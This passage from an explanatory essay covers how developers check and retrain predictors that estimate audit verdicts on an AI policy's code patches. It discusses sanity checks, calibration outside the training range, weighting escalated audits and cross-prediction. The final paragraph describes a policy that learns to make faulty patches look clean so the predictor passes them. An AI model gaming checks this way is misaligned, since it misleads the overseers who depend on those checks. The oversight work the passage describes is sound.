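For the second check, developers replace the predictor's inputs with noise and see whether its predictions change. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (Deep, 2026) describes a failure that this kind of check caught. An earlier version of the project trained a network to read a dataset and predict how much a statistic calculated from it would vary. The network's average results looked spectacular, but a five-minute test showed that its predictions stayed the same when Deep replaced the data with random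 numbers or zeros. All the training examples from each source had shared one target, so the network had memorised the targets and ignored the data.

A predictor of verdicts can be accurate without examining the patch. If the full process approves 900 of every 1,000 patches, a predictor that scores every patch 0.90 is perfectly calibrated on average and right about 900 of them. It would also give a page of random characters 0.90. Developers can also test a predictor by swapping patches between bug reports. If the scores hardly change, they depend little on whether the patch fixes the reported bug.

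Passing this check shows only that the predictor uses its input, so the predictor that looked for tidy code would pass. The check also doesn't show how a predictor behaves on unfamiliar cases. Deep's corrected network responded strongly to its data, and its 95% confidence intervals were accurate within the range it had trained on. On two kinds of data outside that range, the intervals contained the true value only 5% and 10% of the time. When he trained a network on a range that included such data, its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

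### Retraining on audited cases

Audits can widen a predictor's training data in the same way, because they supply real verdicts on the policy's current outputs. If developers also train on escalated cases, they have to correct for how they selected those cases. In the example with 400 untidy patches and 30 of the 600 clean ones, each of those 30 should count 20 times as much as an untidy patch, because it represents 20 clean patches.

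Developers should use new audits to measure the current predictor before adding them to its training data. Once the predictor has trained on a case, its score on that case no longer shows how well it does on others. Talwar (2026) proved in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that when evaluators see only a model's outputs on cases it may have trained on, they can measure its performance reliably only if a small number of distinct cases make up most of its work. That may be true of a transit agency's chatbot, which gets the same question about monthly passes again and again, but patches are unlikely to repeat that way, so each retrained predictor needs fresh audits.

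Setting some audits aside for measurement leaves fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use each audited case for both. Developers divide the cases into groups. For each group, they train a predictor on all the other groups and measure its errors on that group. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower confidence intervals than using half the cases for training and the other half for measuring errors.

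Retraining can correct how the predictor scores the evidence it is given, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Once the policy has learned to make every patch look clean, retraining on 400 audits would lower the score of a clean-looking patch from 0.98 to about 0.90. The policy would gain less from tidying its code, but the predictor still could not distinguish the faulty patches from the good ones. The audit logs can help with that if they record why patches failed. If many of the 40 faulty patches crashed on orders with no currency, developers can run every new patch on a few such orders and add the results to the predictor's input.
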